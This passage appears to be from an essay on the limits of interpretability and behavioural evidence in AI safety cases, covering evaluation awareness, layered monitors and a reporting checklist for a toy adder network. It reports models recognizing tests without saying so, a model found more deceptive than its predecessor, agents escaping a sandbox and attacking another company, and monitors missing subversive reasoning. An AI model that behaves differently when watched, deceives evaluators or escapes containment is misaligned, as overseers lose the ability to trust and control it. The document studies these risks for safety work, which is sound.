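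Later training can also make earlier evidence out of date, because it changes the network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, weights and training data, and asks what a finding about one instance implies about others. He compared nine existing versions of each of four small language models. The versions of each model differ only in their random starting weights. He looked for attention heads that attend to the word just before the current one. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in every version, after about two billion tokens, but their position in the network was much less consistent.

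Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so it probably changes a network less than training it again from a new random start. Still, Trott's result suggests that the most fragile part of an abstraction is an alignment that names a particular place in the network. That alignment may no longer hold after retraining, even if the network may well still use the same algorithm. Repeating the interchange tests on the weights of each new version would show whether the abstraction still holds.

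Safety can also get worse from one version to the next. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes reporting that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests. Clean results for the earlier model would not have predicted this.

### Models that recognize a test

Users, tasks and weights can all change after testing ends. If a model recognizes tests, they already differ from deployment while they are running.

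In the small network whose two inputs were always equal in testing, no test could show which input controlled the output. Safety tests have a similar limit because every prompt in them is part of a test. If a model has an internal variable for "this is a test", that variable has the same value on every prompt, so more tests of the same kind won't show how the model behaves when the value changes.

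There is good evidence that some models notice when they are being evaluated. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal states into sentences. One copy of the language model writes a description of an internal state, and another copy tries to reconstruct the state from the description. When researchers at Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it pointed to cases in which the model believed it was in an evaluation but did not mention this. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked the cases by other methods.

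Models may behave better when they think someone is testing them, but the effect is hard to predict. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", meaning reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking them. But a failure rate measured in testing could be higher or lower than the rate in deployment, and we cannot tell which from the size of the test sample.

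Interpretability could help with this problem in a way that further behavioural tests cannot. If researchers could find the part of the model's internal state that represents "this is a test", they could set it to the opposite value and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They would have to check that the altered state resembles one that occurs in real deployment, since interventions often create states that no input produces.

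### How developers word their evidence

Companies increasingly present this evidence in safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That context is a domain, but one such as "use by employees" is much broader than the input sets in interchange tests.

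*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes arguments that a system cannot cause catastrophic harm, that safeguards would prevent it, and that the system will not use its capabilities to cause it. An argument from lack of capability requires the least coverage of possible inputs, because if a model cannot design a weapon even with the best help, it does not matter which prompt a user sends. Evaluators still have to be confident that their best help was good enough. The argument also stops working as models improve, and the other two depend on how the model or its safeguards behave on untested inputs.

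OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Under the guidelines, developers would track whether models recognize tests and would set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only training, not deployment inside or outside the company.

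Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats pervasive misalignment separately from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some situations. It describes unknown severe pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

The difference in wording matches what tests can cover. Running 10,000 varied tests would almost certainly reveal a fault that appears in 1% of situations and almost certainly miss one with a one-in-a-billion trigger. Anthropic's listed limitations include the possibilities that models recognize evaluations more often than the company believes and that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected.

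Statements in these and other documents commit their authors to very different amounts of evidence:

| Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in Claude Opus 5.5 | the attacks that testers tried |
| A model never attempted subversion during internal deployment | all internal use, as far as monitors could detect it |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | cases that have not happened yet |
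| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | everything the model will do |

The first statement comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. It reports the result of a search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but does not claim that none exist. The next two are among four claims that Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) asks developers to be able to make. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. The other two claims are that training did not reward subversion and that strong tests found no tendency towards it. Researchers can in principle check the claims about training and internal use against records. The claim about detection is harder to support because the model might reason in ways the monitors have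 never encountered.

The last statement is Anthropic's overall judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" after the company disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The company's earlier evidence had not covered those incidents.

These statements rely little on findings about internal states. The three approaches in OpenAI's account of measuring alignment are fixed evaluations, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. All three are based on what a model writes or does. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the internal findings concern particular cases. One well-confirmed case is enough to show that the model sometimes recognizes tests, but estimating how often would require a sample and a known detection rate. None of the statements above includes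 a rule for deciding whether an internal finding applies to a new prompt.

Outside assessors may provide one. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on November 16, 2026. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at the company to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research will examine its four claims and has promised to publish its methods and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.

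### How much to ask of interpretability

Researchers disagree about which of the three claims interpretability should try to support. Some, such as Greenspan and colleagues, want worst-case guarantees. Such a guarantee would still hold if an attacker chose the inputs or the model recognized tests, because it would cover those cases too. Orgad and colleagues ask whether behavioural tests alone are enough to audit a model for backdoors. They argue that alignment cannot be fully established without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimizes for.

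Nobody can yet produce a worst-case claim for a language model, because proofs over certified regions cover only one layer of it at a time. Developers can instead make a worst-case claim about something simpler than the model. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If that barrier holds, it holds for every prompt. But in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke out of an earlier sandbox and attacked another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

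Other researchers want interpretability to be one of several protections. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to a practical goal, and judge their methods by results on those tasks. OpenAI also layers its protections, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm.

Suppose 300 failures a day get past the model's training. A monitor that catches 99% of them leaves 3, and a second check that catches 90% of the rest leaves 0.3, or about two a week, so no single layer has to be close to perfect. But the calculation assumes that the second check works as well on the failures the monitor missed as on failures in general. If the monitor misses a failure because the model's reasoning looks innocent, a second check that reads the same reasoning may miss it too, and all 3 could remain. Developers therefore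 need to test each layer on the cases that got past the others. An internal check could be valuable even if it is mediocre by itself, as long as it fails on different inputs from the other layers.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a chosen task is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. They want researchers to state the exact quantity they estimate, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. For the three-digit adder tested on small digits, the quantity is the IIA on those digits and the interventions are swaps between inputs. The explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart include the two swap directions that score 100%, only one of which works on large digits.

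Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. If a probe can read refusal from a model's internal state, researchers may conclude that the information is present there. If changing that state changes how often the model refuses, they may conclude that the state affects refusal under the tested conditions. They may not conclude that they have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the result extends to new jailbreaks.

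Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A common pattern was to generalize from a single distribution. This was a pilot study, and its results depended on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely by convention. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the field's undeveloped terminology and do not regard the papers' findings as unreliable.

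Their proposal still requires assumptions. The mathematical results they rely on require data in which the relevant concepts vary independently, and they concede that the strongest kind of guarantee is exceptionally difficult to obtain. But stating the quantity, the interventions and the rival explanations takes little effort, and the information is useful both to people who want guarantees and to people who want layers.

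Wording safety claims better may not solve the main problem with safety cases. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects that reviewers, under pressure to let companies continue, will fall back on unprincipled judgements, and companies will carry on as before with the reviewers' approval. His argument is strongest for worst-case claims. For narrower claims, reviewers can at least reject a case whose evidence covers fewer inputs than its conclusion.

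### A reporting statement for one abstraction

Orgad and colleagues' checklist for interpretability research includes realistic settings and results that hold across changes of setting and random seed. A checklist for a causal abstraction needs more specific entries if other people are to rely on the abstraction. The adder is small enough that we can fill in every entry exactly. The alignment maps S to unit A, which carries x + y only up to 9, so the statement is limited to that range.

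| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Swapping unit A changes the network's output as swapping S changes the high-level model's |
| Stated domain | Inputs with x + y of at most 9, which are 550 of the 1,000 possible inputs |
| Test distribution | Base and source drawn independently and uniformly from the domain; every test swaps S and nothing else |
| Sample size and result | All 302,500 ordered pairs; IIA of 100% with no sampling error |
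| Worst case found | No failure inside the domain. Outside it, an error of 9: with base (0, 0, 0) and source (9, 9, 0), the high-level model predicts 18 and the network outputs 9 |
| Shifts tried | One input of the pair has x + y above 9: IIA of 0%. Both do: IIA of 14.1% |
| Rival explanations | Swapping along a direction that combines units A and B equally also scores 100% on the domain |
| Inputs outside the domain | No claim about unit A. A monitor that reads it must first check x + y and send any input with a sum above 9 to a different check |

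For a language model, researchers could rarely test every pair, so the sample-size entry would give the number of independent tests and the upper limit those tests place on the failure rate. The worst-case entry would describe the search method, including the number of steps for a gradient search. The domain would usually depend on a coverage classifier, so the domain entry would include how often the classifier wrongly admits an input, measured on kinds of input absent from its training data.

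Someone deciding whether to rely on the adder's statement would also need to know how often the last entry applies. If all ten digits are equally likely in use, 45% of inputs fall outside the domain, so the bound at the start of this section allows an error rate of up to 45%, even though the network makes no errors.
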